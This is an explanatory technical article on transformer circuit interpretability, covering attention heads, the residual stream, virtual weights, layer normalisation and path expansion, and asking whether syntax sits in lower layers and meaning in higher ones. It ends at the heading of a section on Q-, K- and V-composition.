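# Transformer circuits and the order of syntax and semantics across layers

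## The parts of a transformer and the levels of linguistic description

A transformer is a neural network that processes text through a stack of layers, all built to the same design. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe it as the standard architecture for large language models, which produce text by predicting one word or word fragment after another. Each word or fragment has a vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer adds something to it. One common view is that lower layers, those nearest the input, capture syntax, while higher layers integrate meaning and world knowledge. This view grew out of experiments on an older kind of network. Many of the tools for finding out what a given layer computes came from a separate line of research that began with image classifiers.

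### From a sentence to a prediction

Before a transformer processes the unfinished sentence "Marie Curie said she came from", the model's software splits it into tokens, the units of a fixed vocabulary. Rare words often break into several tokens, but this example treats each of the six words as one token. The model then looks up a vector for each token in a table, the embedding matrix, and usually mixes in a signal for the token's position. At this stage the vector for "she" contains no information about Marie Curie and is the same as in any other sentence with "she" as the fourth token.

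Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, consists of several heads working in parallel. At "she", a head computes a weight for every token available to it, collects information from those tokens' vectors in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the vector for "she". A head that put most of its weight on "Curie" could add information about the person named. The second part, the MLP layer, works on each token separately. *Formulation* (Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii, 2024) describes how the MLP layer expands the vector, often to four times its length, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back to the original size. Each unit in the expanded vector acts as a pattern detector, and the better the input matches its pattern, the more of a fixed output vector it adds. After attention has added information about "Marie" to the vector for "Curie", for instance, an MLP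 layer could respond to the full name and add information associated with the physicist.

The running total that both parts add to is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, define it as the sum of the original embedding and the output of all previous layers. For token $i$ at layer $l$,

$$x_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

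where $a$ is the combined output of the attention heads and $m$ the output of the MLP layer. The stream does no processing of its own. In small models it has hundreds of dimensions, and in large ones the number can reach the tens of thousands.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final token, "from", by an output matrix called the unembedding. This produces a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and another function turns the scores into probabilities. A well-trained model should score "Poland" well above "Norway", and both above "quickly". Because the prediction depends directly on only the vector at "from", attention heads must carry there any information about Curie computed at earlier tokens.

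Layer normalisation recentres and rescales a vector before part of a layer takes it as input. According to lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2025), this keeps the values in a range that suits training. Elhage and colleagues leave it out of their equations, arguing that it merges into the neighbouring weights up to a variable scaling. That is reasonable for most purposes, but it means that one layer's share in the final logits depends on a scale that all the layers set together.

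From here on, "layer" means one attention part plus the MLP that follows it, and layer 0 means the embeddings. Depth is a layer's position in the stack. Models vary widely in their number of layers (GPT-3 has 96), so comparisons between them often use relative depth, where layer 12 of 24 corresponds to layer 48 of 96.

The original transformer, built for translation, joined an encoder and a decoder, and many later models keep only one. An encoder such as Google's BERT reads the whole sentence in both directions and learns mainly by filling in hidden words. A decoder such as GPT-3 lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens, and learns to predict the next one. Given the completed sentence, an encoder's vector for "Curie" can include information from "she" and "Poland". In a decoder, those words come too late to affect the vector for "Curie", so a link between the name and the pronoun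 can appear only at "she" or later. A decoder also has to turn the vector for "from" into a prediction of the next word, "Poland". If a grammatical property becomes harder to recover near the top of a decoder, this switch to prediction may be the reason.

### The labels of the classical pipeline

Before neural networks became standard, language software commonly ran in stages. One program tagged each word, the next parsed the sentence, and later ones identified names, roles and references. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) turned these stages into tests for the layers of BERT, and their labels have become the usual vocabulary for the debate.

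| Label | What it marks | In "Marie Curie said she came from Poland" |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | The class of each word | "came" is a past-tense verb, "she" a pronoun |
| Constituents | Phrases nested inside larger phrases | "from Poland" sits inside "came from Poland" |
| Dependencies | Links between a word and the word that governs it | "she" depends on "came" as its subject |
| Named entities | Names, with a type for each | "Marie Curie" is a person, "Poland" a country |
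| Semantic roles | Who did what to whom | Marie Curie is the speaker; Poland is the origin |
| Coreference | Expressions that refer to the same thing | "she" is Marie Curie, on the natural reading |

Tenney and colleagues added two less traditional tasks. Semantic proto-role labeling breaks a role down into properties, such as whether a participant acted on purpose, and relation classification names the relation between two nouns. The correct answers came from existing collections labeled by human annotators. Five of the six labels in the table came from OntoNotes 5.0, and the sixth, dependencies, came from the English Web Treebank.

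Parts of speech, constituents and dependencies count as syntax because they describe how words combine, regardless of meaning. Semantic roles and coreference count as semantics. Named entities are partly syntactic and partly semantic. Capital letters and a neighbouring "said" are strong clues that "Marie Curie" is a person, but in "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", a sentence that Tenney and colleagues examined, "toronto" is a baseball team, not a city. To recognise this, a reader needs the semantic role (Toronto is the one being beaten) and some knowledge of sport.

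The labels in the table don't capture world knowledge. Replacing "Poland" with "Norway" in the example leaves the word classes, the phrases, the roles and the reference of "she" unchanged, but Curie did not come from Norway. Correct parsing and role labelling are therefore not enough for a model to predict the right country. A test built only from pipeline labels can support the claim that higher layers integrate meaning, but it doesn't test the claim about knowledge, though people often state the two together.

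### Where the claim about layers comes from

The claim to be tested is that lower layers capture syntax and higher layers integrate meaning and world knowledge. Its usual starting point is ELMo, a system that gives each word a vector that depends on its sentence (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018, *Deep contextualized word representations*). ELMo used LSTMs, networks that read a text one word at a time and carry a memory forward, rather than a transformer. One two-layer stack of LSTMs read left to right and predicted the next word, and another read right to left and predicted the previous one.

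Peters and colleagues tested each layer on two tasks. For syntax, they trained a linear classifier to predict parts of speech in *Wall Street Journal* text. For meaning, they used word-sense disambiguation, which means deciding, for instance, whether "play" refers to a move in baseball or a piece of theatre. They averaged the vectors for each sense in an annotated corpus, then assigned each new occurrence of a word the sense with the nearest average.

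| Layer read | Part-of-speech accuracy (%) | Word-sense score (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | 97.3 | 67.4 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.8 | 69.0 |
| Translation encoder (CoVe), first layer | 93.3 | 59.4 |
| Translation encoder (CoVe), second layer | 92.8 | 64.7 |

The first layer did better on syntax and the second on meaning, both in ELMo and in CoVe, an encoder from a translation system. Peters and colleagues also cited earlier work with similar results, including a 2017 finding by Belinkov and colleagues that the first layer of a two-layer translation encoder was better for predicting parts of speech. The direction of the effect therefore had some support, but the effect was small. ELMo's layers differed by half a percentage point on syntax and by 1.6 points on word sense, where always picking the first sense listed in a dictionary database scores 65.9. Either layer would serve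 for either task, so the figures fall well short of showing a division of labour.

Within months, Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) published a broader study, *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings*, which compared a four-layer LSTM, a six-layer transformer and a sixteen-layer convolutional network. Part-of-speech accuracy peaked in a low layer in all three (the second in the transformer), although it varied little overall, between 97.2% and 97.4%. Constituents were most readable at the same layer as parts of speech or at a higher one.

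Coreference was captured higher in the network than the other linguistic information tested. The test used 904 sentences containing both a pronoun and the noun phrase it refers to. The researchers subtracted the average vector of the surrounding phrase from the pronoun's vector, because local syntax otherwise dominated the signal. They then picked the most similar preceding noun that agreed in number. At the best layers, all near the top, this found the right noun 52% to 57% of the time. Always choosing the first noun that agreed in number was right 47% of the time, and a system built specially for coreference scored 64%.

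This is better evidence for an ordering than the ELMo figures, since it covers more layers and three unrelated designs, one of them a transformer. But some of the results fit the slogan badly. The researchers let separate task systems learn how much to draw on each layer, and the top layers did not get the most weight on any task. The very top seemed to specialise in predicting words. Textual entailment, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, depends on meaning, yet the system using the transformer drew heavily on the embeddings and the first layer above them. Perhaps the task system, which had layers of its own, could work out the meaning from simple inputs. If so, the learned weights are a poor guide to which layers represent meaning.

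Both papers barely address world knowledge. The closest test is a set of analogies in the second paper, such as "Athens is to Greece as Oslo is to Norway", which it calls semantic, as is usual for this benchmark, though they really test geography. The researchers applied them only to the embedding layer and concluded that it encodes word forms faithfully but little semantics. That seems fair for the LSTM, which got 11.5% correct. But the transformer's embeddings scored 48.8%, compared with 79.2% for GloVe, a standard set of fixed word vectors, and 0.5% for vectors made purely from spelling. Nearly half of these facts were therefore recoverable from the transformer before any attention had taken place, so support for the idea that knowledge belongs to the higher layers has to come from elsewhere.

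### Circuits, from vision models to language models

Circuit analysis began with work on an image classifier, without reference to syntax or semantics. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), published in the online journal *Distill*, proposed studying a network neuron by neuron and connection by connection. It examined InceptionV1, which has around 10,000 neurons, and made three claims that it called speculative. The first is that networks are made of features, which are directions in a layer's space of activations that respond to identifiable properties of the input. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which are parts of the network that carry out a computation. The third, for which the paper had only anecdotal evidence, is that similar features and circuits form in different models.

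Their simplest example is a family of neurons in an early layer that respond to curves, each at its own angle. The network builds each curve neuron from simpler curve detectors, giving positive weights to those that lie along the arc and share its orientation, and negative weights to those with the opposite orientation. Later layers combine the curve neurons into detectors for circles and spirals. A follow-up article, *Curve Circuits* (2021), tested this account by setting the weights of a small network by hand. Over a range of radii and angles, the resulting neurons responded much as the original ones did.

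In one of the same classifier's middle layers, a neuron detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the car feature is spread over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons, which works as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together. A linguistic property in a model likewise need not correspond to any single unit.

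Loftus and colleagues credit Elhage and colleagues' 2021 framework as the first work in this line to study language models. Attention heads were a new difficulty, since InceptionV1 has none. Elhage and colleagues began with models of at most two layers and removed the MLP layers, which they reported much less success in understanding. Peters and colleagues had compared their own findings to the progression from simple to complex features in image networks. The resemblance is suggestive, but they measured what a classifier could recover from a layer, whereas Olah and colleagues traced how the weights produce a feature and what later layers do with it.

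### Readable, computed, used

Suppose a researcher trains a probe, a small classifier, on the vectors from layer 10 of a 24-layer model. If the probe correctly identifies "Marie Curie" as the referent of "she" in the example, coreference is readable at layer 10.

Layer 10 may not have computed it. According to Elhage and colleagues, information that a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer deletes it. A head in layer 3 may have made the connection, and the seven layers since then may have left it in place. To find where the computation happened, one has to identify the component that added the information and check what that component was reading. Olah and colleagues did this for the curve neurons by following the weights backwards.

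A probe can also find information that the model does not use. Tenney and colleagues caution that observing a pattern with a probe does not show how the model uses it, and that failing to observe one does not prove its absence. The vector at "from" may well encode that "came" is in the past tense, but the tense might make no difference to whether the next token is "Poland". One could test directly whether the model uses information by replacing what the vector at "from" encodes about Curie with the equivalent for a Norwegian physicist, running the remaining layers, and seeing whether the score for "Norway" rises.

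A piece of information could thus enter the stream at layer 3, remain readable up to layer 20 and affect the output only through a head in layer 18. The claim about syntax uses the word "capture", which could describe any of these layers. In both papers, the layer scores of Peters and colleagues measure what is readable, and their learned layer weights show what was useful to a second network, which may differ from what the language model relies on.

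## Theory: how attention heads move information through the residual stream

Only attention heads can bring information about Marie Curie to the vector for "she", since MLP layers work on each token separately. To describe what information a head can move, Elhage and colleagues rewrote the standard equations in an equivalent form. The new form would be very inefficient to run, but it separates operations that the standard form combines.

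### One attention layer as a sum of heads

In the original transformer, each head in a layer produces a short result vector for every token. The model concatenates these vectors, stacking them end to end, and multiplies the stack by a single output matrix. On this description the output matrix seems to blend the heads. But suppose one cuts the matrix into blocks of columns, one block per head. For $H$ heads with results $r^1, \dots, r^H$,

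$$\begin{bmatrix} W_O^1 & W_O^2 & \cdots & W_O^H \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} r^1 \\ r^2 \\ \vdots \\ r^H \end{bmatrix} = W_O^1 r^1 + W_O^2 r^2 + \cdots + W_O^H r^H$$

Most of the small models that Elhage and colleagues studied have 12 heads, each with a result of 64 numbers. Stacked together, the results are 768 numbers long, the same length as the residual stream. The first 64 columns of the output matrix multiply only the first head's result, the next 64 only the second's, and so on. This is equivalent to each head having its own output matrix and adding its own vector to the stream. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) uses this equivalence to treat the output of a single head as a vector in the residual stream.

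Heads in the same layer compute independently because none takes another's output as input. However, training adjusts them all together, so they may learn related functions. *Multi-Head Attention* (2020) found signs of overlap. The query-key matrices of single heads did not have low rank, but the product for all of a layer's heads together did, which suggests that the heads partly select tokens by the same properties.

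### From three steps to one formula

Take one head, and write $W_O$ for its own block of the output matrix. The head works in three steps:

1. It computes a value vector for each token, $v_j = W_V x_j$.
2. For each destination token $i$, it averages the value vectors using the attention weights, $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$.
3. It projects the result back to the length of the residual stream, $h(x)_i = W_O r_i$.

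Each weight $A_{ij}$ is a single number, so it makes no difference whether the head applies it before or after a matrix. Substituting the first two steps into the third gives

$$h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

To write this for all tokens at once, Elhage and colleagues use the tensor product, $\otimes$. If the tokens' vectors form one long column $x$, then $A \otimes B$ is a large matrix made of blocks, in which the block at row $i$ and column $j$ is $A_{ij}B$. The left factor mixes tokens and the right factor acts on each token's vector. With $I$ for the identity matrix, which changes nothing, the three steps become three products. The rule $(A \otimes B)(C \otimes D) = AC \otimes BD$ then collapses them:

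$$h(x) = (I \otimes W_O)(A \otimes I)(I \otimes W_V)\,x = (A \otimes W_O W_V)\,x$$

The attention weights come from the same residual stream. Each destination token has a query, $q_i = W_Q x_i$, and each source token a key, $k_j = W_K x_j$. The score for the pair is their dot product, $q_i^\top k_j = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j$. If $x$ now stands for a matrix with one column per token, all the scores fit in one expression:

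$$A = \mathrm{softmax}(x^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x)$$

Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by the row's total, so every token's weights are positive and sum to one.

| Symbol | Size | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| $x_j$ | $d_{model}$ numbers | Residual stream of token $j$ |
| $A$ | tokens × tokens | Attention pattern; row $i$ holds the weights that token $i$ gives to its sources |
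| $W_Q, W_K, W_V$ | $d_{head} \times d_{model}$ | Query, key and value weights |
| $W_O$ | $d_{model} \times d_{head}$ | Output weights of this head |
| $h(x)_i$ | $d_{model}$ numbers | What the head adds to token $i$ |

The compact formula for $A$ omits two details that *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) includes. First, the model divides every score by $\sqrt{d_{head}}$ before the softmax. This number is fixed, so $W_Q$ can absorb it. Second, a decoder's mask sets every entry of $A$ with $j > i$ to zero, which no choice of weights could do.

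### Where a head looks and what it copies

The four weight matrices in the two formulas appear only as two products. The QK circuit, $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, determines which tokens a head attends to. The OV circuit, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, determines what the head writes when it attends to a token. The two products share no matrices, so one could change what a head copies from "Curie" to "she" without changing how much "she" attends to "Curie".

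The four matrices have little meaning individually. For any invertible matrix $M$, replacing $W_V$ with $M W_V$ and $W_O$ with $W_O M^{-1}$ changes the value vectors but not the head's output. A similar replacement works for queries and keys. To understand what a head does, it is therefore better to study the products $W_O W_V$ and $W_Q^\top W_K$.

Elhage and colleagues suggest a thought experiment to illustrate the separation between the QK and OV circuits. One runs the model and records every attention pattern, then runs it again with those patterns fixed. Each head's output is now a linear function of the residual stream, because the head only applies $W_{OV}$ and constant attention weights. In normal use a head is not linear, because a change in the residual stream $x$ also changes the attention pattern $A$. The two circuits have separate weights, but both read the same vectors.

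Position can affect where a head looks without entering the residual stream. The models in the 2021 work add a position signal just before computing queries and keys, but not values, so the OV circuit cannot copy it. Rotary encoding, a popular alternative, rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so the matrix linking two tokens varies with the distance between them.

Both products are large matrices of low rank. In a model with a 768-dimensional stream and 64-dimensional heads, $W_{OV}$ is a 768 × 768 matrix, but $W_V$ first reduces each vector to 64 numbers. The head's output is a combination of the 64 columns of $W_O$, so $W_{OV}$ has rank at most 64. At least 704 independent directions in the source token's stream therefore have no effect on what the head copies. The same limit applies to $W_{QK}$, because the score depends on only 64 numbers from each token. A single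 head thus moves only a small part of what a token's vector contains. It could, for example, copy grammatical number and nothing else.

Here is a complete case with a four-dimensional stream and a two-dimensional head. Two tokens start as

$$x_1 = (1,0,0,0), \qquad x_2 = (0,1,0,0)$$

and the OV circuit copies dimensions 1 and 2 into dimensions 3 and 4:

$$W_V = \begin{bmatrix} 1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0 \end{bmatrix}, \quad W_O = \begin{bmatrix} 0&0\\0&0\\1&0\\0&1 \end{bmatrix}, \quad W_{OV} = \begin{bmatrix} 0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0 \end{bmatrix}$$

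Suppose the QK circuit gives token 2 a score of about 2.2 for token 1 and 0 for itself. Since $e^{2.2}$ is about 9, the softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The value vectors are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and their weighted average is $(0.9, 0.1)$. $W_O$ places this in the last two dimensions, so the head adds $(0,0,0.9,0.1)$ and token 2 becomes

$$(0,1,0,0) + (0,0,0.9,0.1) = (0,\,1,\,0.9,\,0.1)$$

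Token 2 still has its own content in the first two dimensions, and the other two now hold content copied mostly from token 1. With attention weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the same OV circuit would have produced $(0,1,0.2,0.8)$. Under the mask, token 1 can attend only to itself and becomes $(1,0,1,0)$.

### Virtual weights, subspaces and bandwidth

Every later layer takes the sum in the residual stream as its input, including what this head has just added. Suppose a neuron in a layer far above has input weights $(0,0,1,0)$, so that it responds only to dimension 3. Multiplying these weights by $W_{OV}$ gives $(1,0,0,0)$. The neuron therefore responds to dimension 1 of whichever token the head attended to, even though no weight matrix in the model connects the two directly. Elhage and colleagues call such products virtual weights. In general, for an earlier layer $l$ and a later layer $m$, they are

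$$W_{in}^{(m)}\, W_{out}^{(l)}$$

where $W_{out}$ is the matrix through which the first layer writes and $W_{in}$ the one through which the second reads. An attention head has three input matrices, for queries, keys and values, and so three sets of virtual weights. If the product is zero, the later component ignores everything the earlier one wrote. A neuron with input weights $(1,1,0,0)$ would ignore the head in the example. Virtual weights describe only the direct route. The layers in between may also respond to the head's output and pass on something of their own, a case of composition.

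The example head reads from one pair of dimensions and writes to another. Each pair spans a subspace, which in a real model need not line up with individual coordinates. Heads of 64 or 128 dimensions in a stream of thousands have room to use separate subspaces, which would let several pairs of layers communicate without interfering with one another. Elhage and colleagues used principal component analysis, which identifies the directions in which data vary most, and found that the token embeddings and unembedding of large models are concentrated in a fairly small fraction of the stream's dimensions, leaving most of the stream free for the layers between.

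Information persists in its subspace because layers only add to the stream, so to delete something a layer has to add its negative, which in the example would be $(0,0,-0.9,-0.1)$. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this in trained models. Some MLP neurons have output weights that point almost opposite to their input weights, so they subtract the pattern that activates them. Some heads attend mainly to the current token and have large negative eigenvalues in $W_{OV}$, so they write back a negated copy of part of what they read. These hints come from inspecting weights, and Elhage and colleagues say that such components may delete information only in certain contexts.

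A model might need to delete information from the residual stream because the stream has limited space. With the usual four MLP neurons per stream dimension in every layer, the first 25 layers of a 50-layer model contain $25 \times 4d = 100d$ neurons, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. These neurons outnumber the stream's dimensions 100 to 1, and the stream connects them to about as many neurons in later layers. Elhage and colleagues concluded that the stream must carry many signals in superposition, sharing directions. But this ratio counts every neuron that could write to the stream. Many neurons are inactive on a given token, and many respond to related things, so the real demand for space could be far below 100 to 1.

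Some recent model designs use hyper-connections, which replace the single residual stream with several parallel streams. *xHC* (2026) builds on this method and argues that a single stream limits how much information can flow between layers. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a language model that uses four streams, and *mHC* (2025), from DeepSeek, reports better performance from a constrained version of hyper-connections. These gains fit *xHC*'s argument but don't prove it, since extra streams also change how a model trains.

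Multiple residual streams complicate the account of persistence. In Motif 3, each layer takes a weighted mix of the four streams as input and distributes its output among them, while a further matrix mixes the streams with one another. Its entries are nonnegative and each of its rows and columns sums to one, so mixing leaves the sum of the streams unchanged, and anything a layer adds persists in that total. But what the layer adds moves from stream to stream, and the mixing weights depend on the token, so the virtual weights between two distant layers are no longer fixed. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most interpretability methods assume one stream and don't transfer directly to these models.

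### Why single coordinates should mean nothing, and sometimes do

Elhage and colleagues say the residual stream has no privileged basis, meaning that nothing in the design favours one set of axes over another. This is because we can rotate every vector in the stream with a matrix $R$ and adjust the weights so that the model's predictions don't change. We multiply each matrix that writes to the stream by $R$ on the left, and each matrix that reads from it by $R^\top$ on the right. A reading matrix $W$ then computes $W R^\top R x = W x$, as before, even though every coordinate of the stream now holds something different. MLP neurons do have a privileged basis, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. It can therefore make sense to study a single MLP neuron, but a single coordinate of the stream should be no more meaningful than a random direction.

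In trained models, the axes of the residual stream are not fully arbitrary. Tim Dettmers had noticed that in large transformers a few coordinates of the stream take values up to 20 times larger than any other. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) found the same effect in a 200-million-parameter model, where a typical layer had 20 to 60 such coordinates out of 1,280. The distribution of values had very heavy tails. If the axes were arbitrary, large features would spread over all the coordinates and the values would be roughly normally distributed.

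They next looked for the cause of the outliers. They suspected layer normalisation, because subtracting the average singles out one direction, but the outliers remained after they replaced it with a version that treats all directions alike. When they rotated the modified model as described above, its loss barely changed. They also trained models with random rotations built in, and these performed as well as the original. The model's function therefore doesn't depend on the axes, so something in training must favour them. They provisionally attributed the outliers to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which adjusts its step size for each parameter separately. A follow-up post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this explanation. It reproduced the outliers in a 12-million-parameter model, and they did not appear when plain gradient descent replaced Adam. The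 mathematical claim still holds, but someone who studies a trained model can't assume that its coordinates are interchangeable.

### Biases

The equations so far omit biases, the constant vectors that many models add after multiplying by a weight matrix. Elhage and colleagues justify this by noting that biases can be stored as weights on an extra dimension of the stream that always equals one. This method is valid, but it keeps the biases in the model rather than dropping them. Whether dropping them does any harm depends on which bias is dropped.

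A key bias $b_K$ adds $q_i^\top b_K$ to every score in token $i$'s row. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change a softmax, so the key bias has no effect. A value bias $b_V$ adds the constant vector $W_O b_V$ to the head's output whatever the attention pattern, because the attention weights sum to one. A query bias $b_Q$ adds $b_Q^\top k_j$ to the score for source token $j$, and this term differs from one source token to the next. It can make a head attend more to certain tokens whatever the destination, so leaving it out would misstate the attention pattern.

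Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, checked this by replacing the biases of a trained encoder, RoBERTa-large, with random numbers between −5 and 5. Sentiment classification accuracy stayed at 96.4% with random key biases, but fell to 70.1% with random query biases and 49.1% with random value biases. The value bias is a constant that carries no information about the text, but training has adapted the later layers to it. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) restates the result for key biases and adds that value biases are redundant in multi-head attention. The issue doesn't arise in many recent models. Ferrando and colleagues note that Llama, PaLM and OLMo have no biases in their attention matrices.

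### Layer normalisation

Normalisation is harder to set aside. Before each part of a layer reads a vector $x$, the model computes

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's own entries, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Subtracting the mean is a fixed linear operation, and so is multiplying by $\gamma$. One can fold both into the next weight matrix and treat $\beta$ as a bias. The division by $\sigma$ won't fold in, because $\sigma$ is different for every token and every input. This is the variable scaling that Elhage and colleagues leave over, and they acknowledge that it makes contributions passing through different layers hard to compare.

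Separate subspaces can still affect one another through normalization, because it rescales the whole vector. In the worked example, token 2's vector is $(0,1,0,0)$, with length 1, before the head acts, and $(0,1,0.9,0.1)$, with length 1.35, afterwards. Suppose the next layer uses RMSNorm, a common variant that skips the mean and only rescales the vector to a standard length. A component that reads only dimension 2 now receives about 26% less than before, although the head wrote only to dimensions 3 and 4.

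Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024), in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, worked out that for this interference to disappear, each kind of information would need a vector of constant length at right angles to all the others, which is a strict condition for training to meet. The interference can also change which token a head attends to most, because each source token has its own scale, and a change in one scale can reorder the attention scores. The destination token's scale multiplies all of its scores equally, so it makes attention sharper or flatter without changing their order.

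To see how much this interference might matter, Menary and colleagues trained a small transformer to do addition and added random noise to the lengths of its query, key and value vectors. Noise of about 11% made 1% of the sharply focused attention patterns switch to another token. Noise of only 1%, applied in all layers at once, lowered accuracy by roughly 10%, mostly through heads that spread their attention widely. These figures measure a small model's sensitivity to artificial noise. The researchers did not observe the interference itself, and a trained model may have learned to keep it small.

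Researchers often estimate a head's direct effect on a logit by holding the final LayerNorm scale at its value in the original run. The exact method subtracts the head's output from the final residual stream and recomputes the scale. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 text sequences. The results differed on average by 49% of the size of the true effect. Treating the scale as fixed is fine for deriving the equations, but it can give badly wrong estimates of a given head's contribution.

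Baroni and colleagues also showed that a model can work without the varying scale. They replaced $\sigma$ with a constant, one normalisation at a time, and trained the model a little further after each step. This worked for all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters, and raised the loss by only 0.03 to 0.10 on a filtered test set. In the resulting models, the two estimates necessarily agree exactly. However, these models don't fully match the originals, because they are overconfident and the largest one fails badly on a few unusual sequences. In the original GPT-2 Medium, certain neurons in the last MLP layer adjust the model's confidence through the normalisation, and they have no effect when the scale is constant. An analysis that treats the scale as constant would therefore miss what these neurons do.

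Even without normalisation, a transformer would be far from linear. Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as having "a deeply linear structure", but an undated note, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, objects that the stream is merely additive. Adding a vector at layer 10 doesn't simply shift the vector at layer 20 by the same amount, because every layer in between receives a different input and produces a different output. The objection is correct for full transformers. The exact linear results hold for models without MLP layers, when the attention patterns and scales are fixed. In a full transformer, virtual weights still give one layer's direct effect on another, up to scale, but not its total effect.

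Baroni and colleagues tested attribution patching, which uses gradients to make a linear estimate of how replacing an internal vector with one from another run would change the output. Removing normalisation did not make the estimates more accurate, so the errors probably come from the other nonlinear operations, the MLP layers and the softmax.

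## Theory: how layers combine, and what that implies about depth

An attention head moves information from one token to another in a single step. Heads in different layers can combine these steps, so that one head copies information about "Marie" to "Curie" and a later head copies it from "Curie" to "she". Elhage and colleagues rewrote a stack of layers as a sum, with one term for each route from the input tokens to the logits. They call this path expansion. It is exact only for models without MLP layers, because an MLP's nonlinear function does not split into separate terms. Like the equations for a single head, it also leaves out biases and layer normalisation.

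### From a product of layers to a sum of paths

The smallest case has no layers at all. The model looks up each token's vector in the embedding matrix $W_E$ and immediately multiplies it by the unembedding $W_U$, so a single matrix produces the logits:

$$T_0 = W_U W_E$$

This matrix has an entry for every pair of current token and next token. Since no information moves between tokens, the model can learn at most how often one token follows another in the training text (bigram statistics). It can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but after "came from" it makes the same prediction regardless of who came.

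With one layer, each head adds its output to the embeddings before the unembedding. In the tensor notation used for single heads, the model is a product of three factors:

$$T_1 = (I \otimes W_U)\Big(I + \sum_h A^h \otimes W_{OV}^h\Big)(I \otimes W_E)$$

The $I$ in the middle bracket is the residual stream carrying the embeddings past the heads unchanged. Multiplying out gives

$$T_1 = I \otimes W_U W_E \;+\; \sum_h A^h \otimes \big(W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\big)$$

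The first term is the same as the zero-layer model. Elhage and colleagues call it the direct path, and it appears in the expansion of every transformer. In larger models it no longer matches the bigram statistics exactly, because other terms account for part of them. It tends to cover bigrams that general grammatical rules miss, such as "Obama" after "Barack". In each of the other terms, $A^h$ determines which tokens the head draws on, and $W_U W_{OV}^h W_E$ gives the effect of each source token on the logit of each next token.

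A second layer multiplies the product by another bracket of the same form, and the expansion gains a term for every pair of heads, $h_1$ in the first layer and $h_2$ in the second:

$$T_2 = I \otimes W_U W_E + \sum_{h} A^{h} \otimes \big(W_U W_{OV}^{h} W_E\big) + \sum_{h_1,\,h_2} \big(A^{h_2}A^{h_1}\big) \otimes \big(W_U W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} W_E\big)$$

The middle sum runs over the heads of both layers. With 12 heads per layer, 1 path is direct, 24 go through one head, and 12 × 12 = 144 go through two, for a total of 169. This equals 13 × 13 because at each layer a path either goes through one of the 12 heads or skips the layer.

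Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, derived the same sum some months before Elhage and colleagues, who credit them. For a network of $L$ layers with $H$ heads each, they count the paths through exactly $l$ heads as

$$\binom{L}{l} H^l$$

The number of paths grows quickly with depth. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has about 23 trillion, and roughly three quarters of them pass through 11 or 12 heads. Nobody could inspect them one by one, so the expansion is useful only if most of the paths are negligible or act in groups.

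### Freezing the attention patterns

The formulas for $T_1$ and $T_2$ look linear, but they contain the attention patterns, which depend on the text. Freezing the patterns recorded on one sentence, as in the thought experiment for a single head, leaves only constant matrices. If each token enters as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 at that token's place in the vocabulary and zeros elsewhere, the logits are now a linear function of the tokens. In a one-layer model, for instance, the logit for "Poland" at the token "from" is

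$$(W_U W_E)_{\text{Poland},\,\text{from}} + \sum_h \sum_j A^h_{\text{from},\,j}\,\big(W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\big)_{\text{Poland},\,t_j}$$

where $t_j$ is the token at position $j$. The contributions of "Marie", "Curie" and "said" simply add up, and one can read each of them off the weights. Replacing "Curie" with "Bohr" would also change where the heads look, so a frozen calculation divides up the prediction for the recorded sentence exactly but is no reliable guide to what the model would do with a different one.

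Freezing the attention patterns also lets us measure how much paths of each length matter without computing them separately. Elhage and colleagues first run the model to record the patterns. They then run it again with those patterns, saving each head's output but adding nothing to the stream, so that only the direct path reaches the logits. On the next run they add the saved outputs in place of the new ones, which brings in the paths through one head, and a further run brings in the paths through pairs of heads. The drop in loss from each run to the next measures what the added paths contribute. In a small two-layer model, the 144 pairs contributed little, though Elhage and colleagues thought they might matter more in larger models.

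But the recorded patterns come from the full model. A second-layer head may attend to "Curie" only because of something a first-layer head wrote there, and freezing the patterns preserves that influence in every run. The method therefore tests only one of the ways layers can work together.

### Q-, K- and V-composition

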